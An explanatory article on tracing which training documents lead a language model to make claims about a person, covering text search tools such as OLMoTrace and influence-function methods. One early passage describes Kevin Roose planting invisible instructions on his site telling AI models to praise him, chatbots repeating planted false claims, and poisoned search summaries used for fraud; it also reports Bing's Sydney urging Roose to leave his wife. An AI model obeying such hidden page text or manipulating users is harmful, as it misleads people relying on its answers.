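# Tracing which training documents produce a language model's claims about a person

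## What does it mean to find the source of a claim about a person?

Training data attribution is the attempt to estimate which training documents are responsible for a language model's output. A language model is a program that learns to write by predicting text, much of it from the web, and that text names millions of people. The model's answers repeat some of what others have written about these people, garble some of it, and occasionally contain judgements that nobody wrote. People whom a model describes unfavourably, such as Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, may want to know which documents led to the description.

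In early 2023 Kevin Roose tried the new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. It called itself Sydney, told him it was in love with him and pressed him to leave his wife (Dupré, *Shady Firms Say They're Already Manipulating Chatbots to Say Nice Things*). His article about the conversation appeared on 16 February (Willison, *Notes from Bing Chat*). For months afterwards, readers sent him screenshots of other chatbots that turned hostile when his name came up. An extract from Roose's account on Longreads describes one case involving a version of Meta's Llama 3, which had no connection to Bing or Microsoft and came out more than a year after Sydney. When a user asked how it felt about Roose, it produced a rant of several paragraphs that ended "I hate Kevin Roose."

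According to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*, Roose theorized that developers had trained later systems on his article, and that the systems had learned to connect his name with the demise of a prominent chatbot. Dupré blames the press coverage that followed the article. Nobody ran a test that could decide whether the source was that one document or the many that followed it.

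Roose then tried to repair his reputation, as he described in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024). He added invisible white text to his personal website instructing AI models to portray him favourably. Within days chatbots were praising him and leaving out the earlier negative coverage unless a user asked for it. He could not rule out coincidence. But the hidden text also falsely said he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon, and ChatGPT mentioned this claim, though it labelled it humorous and untrue.

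### Search-based answers and stored claims

The speed of the change suggests that the chatbots fetched Roose's page from the web rather than learned it in training. The first long stage of training takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers can adjust a finished model without repeating that stage, but it is unlikely that several companies collected the page, trained on it and released the result within days. The moon orphanages are better evidence than the change of tone, because presumably no other page carried that sentence, so ChatGPT must have had the text of his site in its input.

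*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between data that shapes an answer through training, which determines the numbers inside the model, and data that the system supplies as context when the user asks. A search-based answer comes from web pages that the system fetches at that point, while a stored claim comes from what the model learned in training, so the model can produce it without a connection to the web.

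Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, ran a cleaner version of Roose's experiment in 2026. He published a page on his own site that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours, he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. A Business Insider reporter then tried to take the top ranking from him with her own page and failed. Germain attributed her failure to his BBC article and several blog posts, which had by then repeated his version and given it more weight in search, even though the BBC article called it untrue.

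Some such cases are serious. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the FBI alleges an Oregon man used manipulated Google summaries to pass as an American football player and, with a partner, took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

Search-based answers often link to the pages the system fetched, but these links are only a fair guide to where a claim came from. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited source. Search-based answers should still be fairly easy to trace, because the company that runs the system could at least log the pages it fetched.

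Stored claims are much harder to trace, and training data attribution mainly deals with these. The Llama 3 rant was probably one, since people often run that model without web search. Editing a web page doesn't change a stored claim until someone trains the model again. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Roose that a memorized piece of web text is "memorialized in the language model." The two routes also mix, because training still affects what a model mentions after reading a fetched page, and in what tone. A rough check is to switch web search off and ask the same question several times. If the claim keeps coming back, the model has probably stored it.

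### How training stores a claim

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; an unusual surname may take several. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained the models in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* on a public collection of English web text containing 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Leading commercial models are trained on much more text.

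The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they can be pictured as the strengths of connections in a very large network. Together, they determine the probability of each possible next token after any stretch of text. The biggest model that Chang and colleagues trained had 8 billion parameters.

The loss measures how badly the model predicted the token that came next. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Adding up the losses over a passage gives one number for how badly the model predicted the whole passage.

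The gradient of the loss on a piece of text gives the direction and amount by which training on that text would change each parameter to lower the loss. Each training step combines the gradients from a batch of passages and moves every parameter a little.

Pretraining consists of a huge number of such steps over a large text corpus, and it gives the model most of its general knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, some written by other models, and reward answers that people prefer. A judgement about a person could enter at either stage, so searching only the pretraining text may miss it.

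Training does not record what the model learned from each document. A passage about Roose shifts billions of parameters by tiny amounts, and the next passage, which may be about an unrelated subject, shifts the same parameters again. Researchers therefore have to reconstruct the connection between a claim and its source afterwards. They can search the training text for wording that resembles the claim, or they can compute an influence score, which compares the gradients of the claim and of a document to estimate how the model would differ without that document.

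### Three kinds of claim

What counts as a source depends partly on the kind of claim the model made. A factual claim reports something a reader could check against records, such as where a person was born or whether a court convicted them. A false claim can still be factual in this sense, as with the Nobel Prize for moon orphanages. An evaluative claim judges a person, for example by calling them "unreliable" or "widely admired", and "I hate Kevin Roose" is an almost purely evaluative claim.

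Some claims mix fact and judgement, and much of the damaging material about people probably takes this form. "Known for unreliable audits" implies that the person carries out audits and that others associate her with bad ones, both of which one could investigate. It also judges her work. Tracing may work well for one part of such a claim and badly for the other. A staff directory can establish that someone is an auditor, but a document can make a model more likely to write "unreliable" without containing that word or a synonym.

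Most tests of tracing methods use facts, because facts are easy to score. Chang and colleagues, for example, use triples such as (Carleton College, country, USA).

### Contributing and supporting sources

Two research communities use the word "attribution" for different things. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) sets out the difference formally. A "corroborative" source is a document that states the claim word for word, validly paraphrases it, or logically implies it, whether or not the model learned the claim from that document. The document may come from inside or outside the training data. If a different model produced the same sentence, the same documents would support it.

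A contributing source, which Worledge and colleagues call "contributive", is a training document whose presence changed how likely the model is to make the claim. Identifying one means comparing the model with the same model trained without that document. Worledge and colleagues offer two ways to score the comparison. The usual way is to measure how much the loss on the claim changes. The other, which they propose as a direction for future work, is to check whether the meaning of the answer changes. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a document changes the answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document contributed under the second method, because the precise figure is gone. If the answer becomes "3,475,000 meters", the document did not contribute, because the meaning is the same. The choice of method matters because removing a document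 can make a claim slightly less likely while the model goes on making it.

A document can contribute to a model's claim without supporting it. Chang and colleagues asked their 8-billion-parameter model where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, and it correctly answered Addis Ababa. TrackStar, their method for estimating influence, ranked a biography of someone else first among all 365 million passages. Its subject was Alemayehu G. Mariam, a political science professor in California, and the passage does not state where Shumye died. The researchers suggest that when a model has learned little about a person, it may fall back on statistical associations, such as those between names and nationalities. The ranking is an estimate, and nobody retrained the model without the professor's biography to confirm it. There is stronger evidence for the general pattern from a test in which the researchers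 gave the finished model one extra training step. Training on sentences known to state a fact raised the probability of the right answer by 0.52% on average. Training on the sentences TrackStar picked raised it by 0.90%, although many of those did not state the fact.

This result is awkward for a person with a grievance, because the page that made the model more likely to make a claim about her may be about a stranger who shares her first name.

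The opposite case is a document that supports a claim without contributing to it. A page that was never in the training data, perhaps because its author published it too late, is a trivial example. The same can happen with text the model trained on. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 models on invented facts about invented people, for instance that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". They wrote 30 such facts with the name first, each in 30 wordings. Given a name, the largest model produced the right description half the time. Given the description, it named the right person 0% of the time, and the probability it assigned to the correct name was no higher than for a random name from the set. All 30 wordings of the Barrington fact support the answer "Daphne Barrington", but training on them didn't make that answer detectably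 more likely.

Newer models show a milder form of this. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked in the usual direction and 74% in reverse. Reversed questions were no harder when they were multiple-choice, so the models could often recognise a name that they failed to recall. But the underlying effect remains. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on relations in one direction only, and it gave almost no correct answers in the other direction until they changed the training data. The two findings are compatible because ordinary web text often gives a fact in both orders. Both findings mean that whether a document contributes to a claim depends on the question the claim answers. A document might help a model answer "Who is Daphne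 Barrington?" but not "Who directed the film?"

### Mara Ellquist and her six documents

Mara Ellquist is a fictional city auditor. A user asks a model about her with web search off, and the answer describes her as "known for unreliable audits". Six documents mention her.

| Document | Does it support the claim? | How it might contribute |
|---|---|---|
| A critical blog post | Yes | It ties her name to bad audits |
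| A reworded copy of the post | Yes, in other words | As the post does, and the training data may hold only this version |
| A neutral biography | No | It teaches the model that she is an auditor, which makes "audits" likelier after her name |
| Her own report on another official's misconduct | No | It puts her name close to words like "misconduct" and "unreliable records" |
| A favourable profile | No, it contradicts the claim | It probably makes the claim less likely |
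| A summary written by a model | Yes, it repeats the criticism | As the post does, but only if it existed in time for training |

Suppose all six were in the training data and the developer could retrain the model at will. The model now completes "Mara Ellquist is known for" with "unreliable audits" 6% of the time. Retraining without the blog post lowers the figure to 5.5%, and so does retraining without the reworded copy, because the model can still learn the claim from whichever one remains. Removing both lowers it to 1%. Removing only Ellquist's own report lowers it to 4%, and removing only the favourable profile raises it to 8%.

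These numbers are made up but plausible, and they make "the source" hard to identify. Ellquist's report about somebody else is the largest single contributor to the claim as measured by the leave-one-out effect, which is the change from removing one document. A developer who wanted to know why the model makes the claim would need to know that. It would be of little use to Ellquist, because the report doesn't criticize her and she would be unlikely to want it deleted. She is more likely to want to know about the blog post, which started the criticism and directly supports the claim, even though removing it alone changes almost nothing. If the blog had blocked the developer's web crawler and the crawler had collected only the copy, the post would not be a contributing source at all, even though the accusation began there.

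The source of an accusation could mean the document that first made it, the documents the model learned it from, or the documents whose removal would stop the model from repeating it. In Ellquist's case these are different sets of documents, and her legal rights over the claim are a separate question.

She also cannot run the retraining experiment, and probably cannot even find out which of the six documents the developer used. Wührl and colleagues point out that commercial services do not disclose their training data, and describe attribution for language models as "still largely unsolved." An outsider has to search a public collection of web text that probably resembles the training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) did this to look for the kinds of web text behind the tendency of some models to become broadly harmful after narrow training on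 bad examples. The paper cautions that the documents it found may not have been in the models' training data, and that its method does not establish that they caused anything. If Ellquist found the blog post in a public collection, she would likewise have only a supporting source and a reason to suspect that it contributed to the claim.

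## How can searching the training text find candidate sources?

A developer, or an outsider with a similar collection of text, can search the training text for possible sources of a claim. This requires no access to the model's parameters, and the best tools can search trillions of tokens in seconds. Exact matching finds the same words in the same order. Keyword ranking scores documents by the words they share with the query, and embedding search compares numerical representations of meaning. The three methods can return quite different documents for the same claim.

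### Three ways to search

Exact matching finds every place where a phrase occurs word for word in the candidate corpus, the set of documents the tool can search, but it misses passages that differ by even one word. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) also matches words with similar meanings and allows for an extra or missing word. In 1.4 trillion tokens, a search for "olympics gold medalist" also found "olympic gold medallist", as well as "olympics silver medalist", which is a different claim. The method works word by word, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States".

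Keyword ranking ignores word order. The standard formula, BM25, scores a document by adding up a contribution from every word in the query:

score = sum over query words of w × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document. If the word occurs in n of the N documents in the corpus, its weight w is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)). The constants k and b are settings, often about 1.2 and 0.75. In a corpus of a billion documents, a surname that occurs in six of them has a weight of 18.9, while a word that occurs in a hundred million has a weight of 2.3. Each additional mention of a word adds less to the score, so in a document of average length, ten mentions count about twice as much as one. The length term lowers the scores of long documents, which match more words by chance.

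BM25 ignores word order, so it can find a document that uses the same words in another order, but it also gives "the auditor criticised the mayor" the same score as "the mayor criticised the auditor". It cannot match words with similar meanings, such as "unreliable" and "untrustworthy".

Embedding search can make the first of those connections. A separate model turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and gives similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. The search tool computes vectors for the corpus in advance, computes one for the query, and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to it in direction. Closeness is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The search is imprecise, and Yoneda and colleagues say it captures "coarse topic similarity".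 A passage that praises someone's audits can have a similar vector to one that attacks them, and an unusual surname may barely change the vector.

### Searching for Ellquist

Suppose the model answers, "Mara Ellquist is a city auditor known for unreliable audits." The corpus contains all six documents about her, and each includes her full name. The exact search looks for "known for unreliable audits", and the other two use the query "Mara Ellquist known for unreliable audits".

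| Document | Its key words | Exact matching | BM25 rank | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical blog post | "is known for unreliable audits" | Found | 1 | High |
| Reworded copy | "her reviews cannot be trusted" | Missed | Joint 5 | High |
| Neutral biography | "is a city auditor" | Missed | Joint 5 | Middling |
| Her own report | "found unreliable records" | Missed | Joint 3 | Low |
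| Favourable profile | "admired for careful audits" | Missed | Joint 3 | High |
| Model-written summary | "critics call her audits unreliable" | Missed | 2 | High |

The BM25 ranks assume that the documents are equally long and that "unreliable" and "audits" are equally rare. The embedding column is a guess at how a typical embedding model would behave.

BM25 finds all six documents because so few contain the surname, but it ranks the profile that contradicts the claim above the reworded copy of the claim. Embedding search ranks the copy higher. However, it would probably miss Ellquist's own report, the largest single contributor in the retraining example, because thousands of other pages also discuss official misconduct.

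Ellquist would probably do best to search for her name alone and read every result, because more elaborate searches can go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. The public search service of infini-gram, an exact-match engine for very large corpora, can look for two phrases near each other. But according to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, when a phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the service by default checks only a random 50,000 of the documents that contain it. "Unreliable" almost certainly has more matches than that in a corpus of trillions of tokens, so a search for her name near "unreliable" could return nothing even if the blog post is there.

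### How OLMoTrace works

In April 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released OLMoTrace, a tool that combines exact matching with BM25 (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). After a user asks one of Ai2's Olmo models a question and clicks a button, the tool highlights parts of the answer that occur word for word in the model's training data and lists documents that contain them.

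Ai2 indexes the corpus in advance with infini-gram, because reading all of it for every question would take far too long. The index is a suffix array. A suffix is the text from a given word to the end, and the array lists the starting positions of all suffixes, sorted by the suffixes' alphabetical order. For the text "the city audits the auditor", the order is "auditor", "audits the auditor", "city audits the auditor", "the auditor" and then the complete text, so the array reads 5, 3, 2, 4, 1. This puts the two occurrences of "the" next to each other. To find a phrase, the computer checks whether it comes before or after the middle entry alphabetically, discards the other half of the list, and repeats. About 40 such steps are enough for trillions of tokens. According to *Infini-gram* (2024), the index takes seven bytes per token, two for the text and five for the position. At that rate, the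 index for OLMo 2's training data takes about 32 terabytes.

The tool then finds the longest match in the corpus starting from each token of the answer. This takes one lookup per token, to find where the text from that token onwards would fall in the sorted list. Of the two entries on either side of that position, the one that shares more of the text's beginning gives the longest match. The tool discards matches that run past the end of a sentence or split a word, and any match that lies inside a longer one.

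Next the tool filters the matches by rarity. A token's frequency is its share of the training data, and the tool multiplies together the frequencies of all the tokens in each match. It keeps the matches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, rounded up, so it keeps 23 for an answer of 458 tokens. Liu and colleagues first kept the longest matches, but this led to less relevant documents.

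For each remaining match, the tool fetches up to ten passages that contain it, choosing ten at random if there are more. It merges overlapping matches and also merges passages from the same document. Finally, BM25 ranks the documents, using the user's question and the full answer as the query. BM25 only reorders what exact matching has already found, so a page could share every important word with the answer and still not appear.

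The longest match starting at Ellquist's name would be "Mara Ellquist is a city auditor", from the biography, and another match would be "known for unreliable audits", from the blog post. Her own report also contains her name, but the tool discards that match because it lies inside the biography's longer one. So the tool doesn't return the report, and it doesn't return the profile, the reworded copy or the summary either. Because the sentence is under 20 tokens long, the rarity filter would keep only one match if the sentence were the entire answer. That would probably be the match with her name, so the tool wouldn't return the blog post either. The blog post would be more likely to be returned if the answer were several paragraphs long.

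### Speed, relevance and coverage

OLMoTrace searches all of a model's training data, including the post-training data. For OLMo 2 32B, the largest model it supported at launch, that is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, OLMoTrace took an average of 4.46 seconds to find the matches and fetch the documents.

Liu and colleagues also asked a human expert to rate the top five documents that an early version of the tool found for each conversation, from 0 for a different topic to 3 for a direct match in topic and scope. The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. The researchers then had GPT-4o rate the same results, which it scored slightly lower, and used its ratings to improve the settings. GPT-4o's scores for the final version averaged 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the top five.

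GPT-4o gave 55% of the top five documents a 2 or a 3, so nearly half were off topic or too general. The 55% may overstate how well the tool works, since the researchers chose its settings with the help of the same rater. The ratings also cover only topic, so a page on exactly the right subject gets a 3 whether or not the model learned anything from it.

At launch, OLMoTrace covered OLMo 2 32B, OLMo 2 13B and a smaller model called OLMoE, according to Ai2. Ai2 extended it to Olmo 3 in November 2025. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announced an updated version, Olmo 3.1, that December, and Data Phoenix, a trade newsletter, reports that OLMoTrace also works with Olmo 3.1. Ai2 did not mention OLMoTrace when it released Olmicro, a set of small research models, on 30 November 2026.

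An outsider can also search some of the data directly. In June 2026 infini-gram offered public indexes of the OLMo 2 and OLMoE training data, and of older collections such as the Pile and C4, but none for Olmo 3. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) lists the datasets behind Olmo 3.1, so someone could index them, but the index would take up about 40 terabytes because the datasets contain nearly six trillion tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) presents a compressed index 7% the size of an ordinary suffix array index. Its developers run a public search service that covers a 2025 release of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

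OLMoTrace doesn't cover ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose developers keep their training data private. Those companies could run the same kind of tool themselves, since it works for any model whose provider has the full training data.

### Stock phrases and namesakes

Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, tried OLMoTrace on himself. He is a well-known software developer, so the training data probably contains plenty about him. He had Olmo 3 generate a conference biography, which wrongly included co-founding the AI company Cohere and working at Anthropic. OLMoTrace did not help explain either error. It matched phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", from the biography of a man named Matt Hall, and "societal implications of technology, emphasizing the". None of the documents it highlighted had anything to do with Willison.

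The rarity filter does not stop this, because it can count a long run of ordinary words as rarer than an unusual name. If a stock phrase has eight tokens that each make up a thousandth of the training data, the product of their frequencies is 10⁻²⁴. For a four-token name whose tokens each make up one ten-thousandth, the product is 10⁻¹⁶. The filter therefore treats the stock phrase as 100 million times rarer than the name.

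OLMoTrace works better on Ai2's own example. According to HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace*, the tool can trace a sentence about Lady Gaga's career to trusted sources. So many pages describe her career that the model's wording is likely to match some of them. But heavy repetition also makes a particular source harder to find. The phrase "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, one of the corpora that infini-gram covers, so ten passages chosen at random are unlikely to include the one somebody wants.

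Names also cause false matches, because the search compares only letters and can't distinguish people who share a name. If a dentist in another country shared Mara Ellquist's name, a search for it would also return complaints from the dentist's patients. A complaint that called the dentist "unreliable" would look like a likely source. Someone with a common name may have to read thousands of such pages. Adding "auditor" to the search would help, but it would also exclude any page about Ellquist that doesn't use that word. A namesake's page may still be relevant, because the model may have mixed up the two people, as it may have done with Alemayehu Shumye and the political scientist.

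### What a match establishes

A match proves that the words were in the candidate corpus. Someone has to read the document and confirm that it is about the right person and makes the claim before calling it a supporting source. For example, "It is a myth that Ellquist is known for unreliable audits" contains the phrase "known for unreliable audits" but denies the claim. Text search doesn't involve the model, so it can't show whether the document is also a contributing source.

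GeekWire gives an example from arithmetic. Anthropic analysed how its Claude model adds 36 and 59, and traced the answer to complex processes inside the model. Ai2 found the same sum, with the answer 95, several times in its own training data, and GeekWire suggests that the model may simply have repeated an answer it had seen. This is possible, but the matches don't establish it, because they come from Ai2's training data rather than Claude's, and a model that has seen the sum could still calculate it.

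Liu and colleagues, who designed OLMoTrace, accept most of this. They warn users not to treat the documents it retrieves as causes of an answer, or even as evidence or citations for it. They offer the tool for exploring where a model may have learned certain word sequences. They thought estimating influence would take too much computation for trillions of tokens, and assumed that documents that share wording with an answer are likely to have influenced it. Ai2 has been less careful in its publicity. In its Olmo 3 announcement, as Willison quotes it, Ai2 told users they could see "not only what the model is doing, but why".

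Hanna Hajishirzi, who leads language research at Ai2, described the designers' position to GeekWire: "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense." The intuition is reasonable for a distinctive sentence of, say, twenty words that occurs in only one document, because a model is unlikely to produce the same sentence by chance. It is much weaker for "known for unreliable audits", because a model could easily put those four words together itself.

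## How do influence methods estimate which documents changed the model?

Influence methods try to estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining, using the model's parameters and gradients rather than the wording of documents.

### The leave-one-out effect

Researchers usually express a document's effect as the loss on the claim after removing the document, minus the loss before. A positive number means the document made the claim more likely. In the invented retraining example, the loss on "unreliable audits" is 2.81 for the full model and 3.22 without Ellquist's own report, a leave-one-out effect of 0.41. Without the favourable profile, the loss falls to 2.53, an effect of −0.29.

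Measuring this for every document takes one training run per document. The corpus that Chang and colleagues used has 365 million passages. If each run took only a day, running them one after another would take a million years.

One could instead train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a score to each document so that the scores best predict how the output varies between models. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, regard this as close to ideal, but say it can require tens or hundreds of thousands of models. Training that many large language models is infeasible.

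### From removal to a formula

The influence function is an old tool from statistics that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. It replaces retraining the model without a document with a calculation on the finished model. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) derives it by treating removal as the end point of gradually giving a document less weight.

Suppose training has reached the lowest point of the average loss over n documents. The gradient, or slope, of the average loss is zero there, since otherwise the loss could still fall. Each document contributes 1/n of its own gradient, and these contributions sum to zero. Removing one document changes the sum by 1/n of that document's gradient, so the parameters move until the sum is zero again.

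How far they move depends on the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move. The Hessian, H, is a matrix of these curvatures with a row and a column for every parameter. A shift in the parameters changes the slope by H times the shift, so the shift that restores the balance satisfies:

H × shift = document gradient / n

Multiplying both sides by the inverse matrix H⁻¹, which amounts to dividing by the curvature, gives the shift. For a small shift, the loss on the claim changes by the claim's own gradient times the shift. This gives the influence formula:

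leave-one-out effect ≈ (1/n) × query gradient · H⁻¹ · document gradient

The query gradient is the gradient of the loss on the claim, and shows which parameters the claim depends on and in which direction. The document gradient shows which parameters the document affected during training. The dots stand for multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Researchers usually drop 1/n when ranking documents because it is the same for every document.

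The inverse Hessian, the least intuitive factor, corrects for curvature. Removing one document hardly moves the parameters where curvature is high, because the rest of the training data tightly constrains them, but it can move them a long way where curvature is low. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), this correction favours influence that is specific to a concept over directions that broadly disturb the model. Such specificity is desirable when tracing a claim about a little-known person.

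The formula is an approximation even in the simplest case. A one-parameter model that learns the average of 2, 4 and 9 arrives at 5. Without the 9, it would arrive at 3, a change of −2. The formula gives −1.33 because it doesn't account for the change in curvature when a number is removed. With a thousand numbers, the error shrinks to a tenth of a percent.

### A worked example

For example, a model could have two parameters, with a curvature of 6 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The query gradient is (2, 1), document A's gradient is (3, 0), and document B's is (1, 3).

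| Document | Score without curvature | Score with curvature |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6 | (2 × 3) / 6 + (1 × 0) / 1 = 1 |
| B | 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 | (2 × 1) / 6 + (1 × 3) / 1 = 3.33 |

Correcting for curvature moves B ahead of A. The first axis might control how readily the model writes about audits after any official's name, and the second might concern Ellquist in particular. A could then be a general page about municipal auditing, and B the critical blog post. Thousands of pages push on the first axis, so removing A would barely change the model. Real parameters don't have such tidy meanings, and a real Hessian also has entries for every pair of parameters, but the correction works the same way.

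### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. No computer can store that matrix, let alone invert it, and the best-known methods differ mainly in how they avoid both steps.

TracIn (2020) leaves out the curvature. A training step on a document moves the parameters along the document's gradient, so it changes the loss on the claim by roughly the step size times the product of the document's gradient and the claim's gradient. TracIn adds up these changes over the steps at which the model saw the document, or in practice over a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. Sindlinger and colleagues test a simpler version, gradient similarity, that uses only the final model. This version would rank A first in the worked example.

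TRAK approximates the network near its final parameters with a much simpler model, a logistic regression that uses each document's gradient as that document's features. Statisticians already had a good formula for the effect of deleting one data point from a logistic regression. The formula requires inverting a curvature matrix, which TRAK builds from products of the documents' gradients after compressing them to keep the matrix small. TRAK also gives less weight to examples that the model already predicts well and averages the results over several trained models.

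*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses these shortcuts mathematically. Replacing the network with a linear model adds substantial error, but highly influential examples still stand out from uninfluential ones. Too much compression can remove that distinction. The formula for deleting a training example adds almost no error. The formal results cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, but Chang and colleagues' largest model had far more parameters than training passages.

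TrackStar, the method that ranked a stranger's biography first for Alemayehu Shumye, corrects for curvature twice. It first divides each entry of a gradient by that entry's typical size, which the training software already tracks. This correction is crude because it treats every parameter separately. TrackStar then compresses the gradients and corrects them again, using a matrix of how their entries vary together.

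Chang and colleagues found that the top results still tended to be passages that imitated the question's wording. They therefore mixed the gradients of the test questions into the matrix, with enough weight to reduce the influence of the roughly 1,000 directions, out of 65,536, that the questions had most in common. For Ellquist, this should lower the scores of pages that merely say somebody "is known for" something, the same kind of stock phrase that distorted OLMoTrace's results.

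K-FAC stays closer to the real curvature. It treats each layer of the network separately and uses the fact that a layer's gradient is the product of two shorter lists, the numbers that enter the layer and the error signal at its output. If the two lists vary independently, two small matrices are enough to describe the layer's curvature. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million parameters, so its full curvature matrix would have 280 trillion entries. The two small matrices have 34 million in total. The lists are not really independent, so EK-FAC makes another pass over the data to correct the strength of the curvature in each direction. Grosse, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

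The extra pass may add little. Sindlinger and colleagues compared the rankings from K-FAC and EK-FAC on a small set of queries. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was at least 0.97. The rankings changed far more when they processed the queries in batches and simplified the query gradients to save memory, as Grosse and colleagues had done. The correlation with their other versions then fell to between 0.20 and 0.75, so two developers could both use EK-FAC and give Ellquist rather different lists of documents.

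### Compressing and normalising gradients

A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so storing one for every document is impractical for a large model. Random projection shortens each gradient by replacing its entries with a smaller number of random mixtures of them, for example sums that randomly add or subtract each entry. The products of the short gradients are close to those of the long ones if enough entries remain, and TrackStar keeps 65,536. The main advantage is that a developer can compute the documents' short gradients once and reuse them for every later claim.

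Normalising deals with documents whose very large gradients make them score highly for almost any claim. Suppose a document C in the worked example has the gradient (30, 0), ten times that of A. With the curvature correction, C scores 10, higher than B, although its gradient lies entirely along the axis where one document matters little. TrackStar divides every corrected gradient by its length, so only its direction affects the score. A and C then both score 0.63, and B scores 0.85.

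Normalising may favour very short texts. Sindlinger and colleagues found fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." among the most influential sentences for facts, and suspect normalising is responsible, because a single name makes up so much of a very short text. A photo caption containing Ellquist's name could rank at the top for the same reason. A normalised score also no longer estimates the size of a document's effect. A score of 0.85 doesn't mean the document accounts for 85% of the claim, or that removing it would change the model's answer.

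### Training on the claim instead

The influence formula gives the same number if the claim and the document are swapped. In the worked example, removing B would raise the loss on the claim by 3.33 units, and if the claim had been in the training data, removing it would have raised the loss on B by the same amount. So one way to find influential documents is to train the model a little on the claim and see which documents' losses change.

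Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, do this in both directions. They train two copies of the finished model for ten steps each on a text that the model wrote, one to make the text more likely and the other to make it less likely. They limit changes to the parameters that matter most for the training data, using a correction similar to the ones for curvature. They then compute the loss on every training passage under both copies and rank the passages by the size of the difference.

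This requires only the training passages' losses, not their gradients. But it requires going through the whole corpus again for each new claim, because there is nothing to store and reuse. The approach also assumes that the symmetry roughly holds for real networks, where the formula is only approximate. Ko and colleagues called this the "mirrored influence hypothesis" in 2024.

To check the results, Berdoz and colleagues retrained a small model without the passages that the method ranked highest. The loss on the generated text rose more than when they removed the passages ranked highest by BM25, an embedding search or TrackStar. This is the right kind of test, but it covered only four texts generated by a model trained on two million tokens of literature.

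The ranking uses the absolute size of the change, so a document that made the claim about a person less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely. The profile praising Ellquist's audits could appear next to the blog post attacking them. Someone looking for the origin of an accusation would want the ranking to keep the sign of the difference, which would be an easy fix.

### What the formula measures in a neural network

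The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Both assumptions can hold for some simple models. They usually fail for neural networks, because developers stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, and the loss around the final parameters is flat in some directions and curves downwards in others.

This matters because the formula divides by the curvature. If the curvature on the second axis of the worked example were 0.01 instead of 1, B's score would rise from 3.33 to about 300. If it were −1, the score would be −2.67, and B would appear to have made the claim less likely. If it were zero, the score would be undefined.

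Researchers have two standard fixes. They replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a similar matrix that never has negative curvature for the usual loss functions. They also add a small positive number, the damping, to the curvature in every direction. Damping makes the calculation stable, but it also affects the ranking. With a damping of 1, B still scores higher than A in the worked example, 1.79 to 0.86. With damping above 14, A ranks first again, because the damping outweighs the difference in curvature between the two axes.

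Even with these fixes, the results often disagree with retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why. They split the disagreement into five parts:

- Retraining starts from scratch, while the formula describes small changes to a finished model.
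- Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were.
- Training stopped early, so some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer rather than from losing the document.
- The formula treats a curved relationship as a straight line.
- The software only approximates the division by the curvature.

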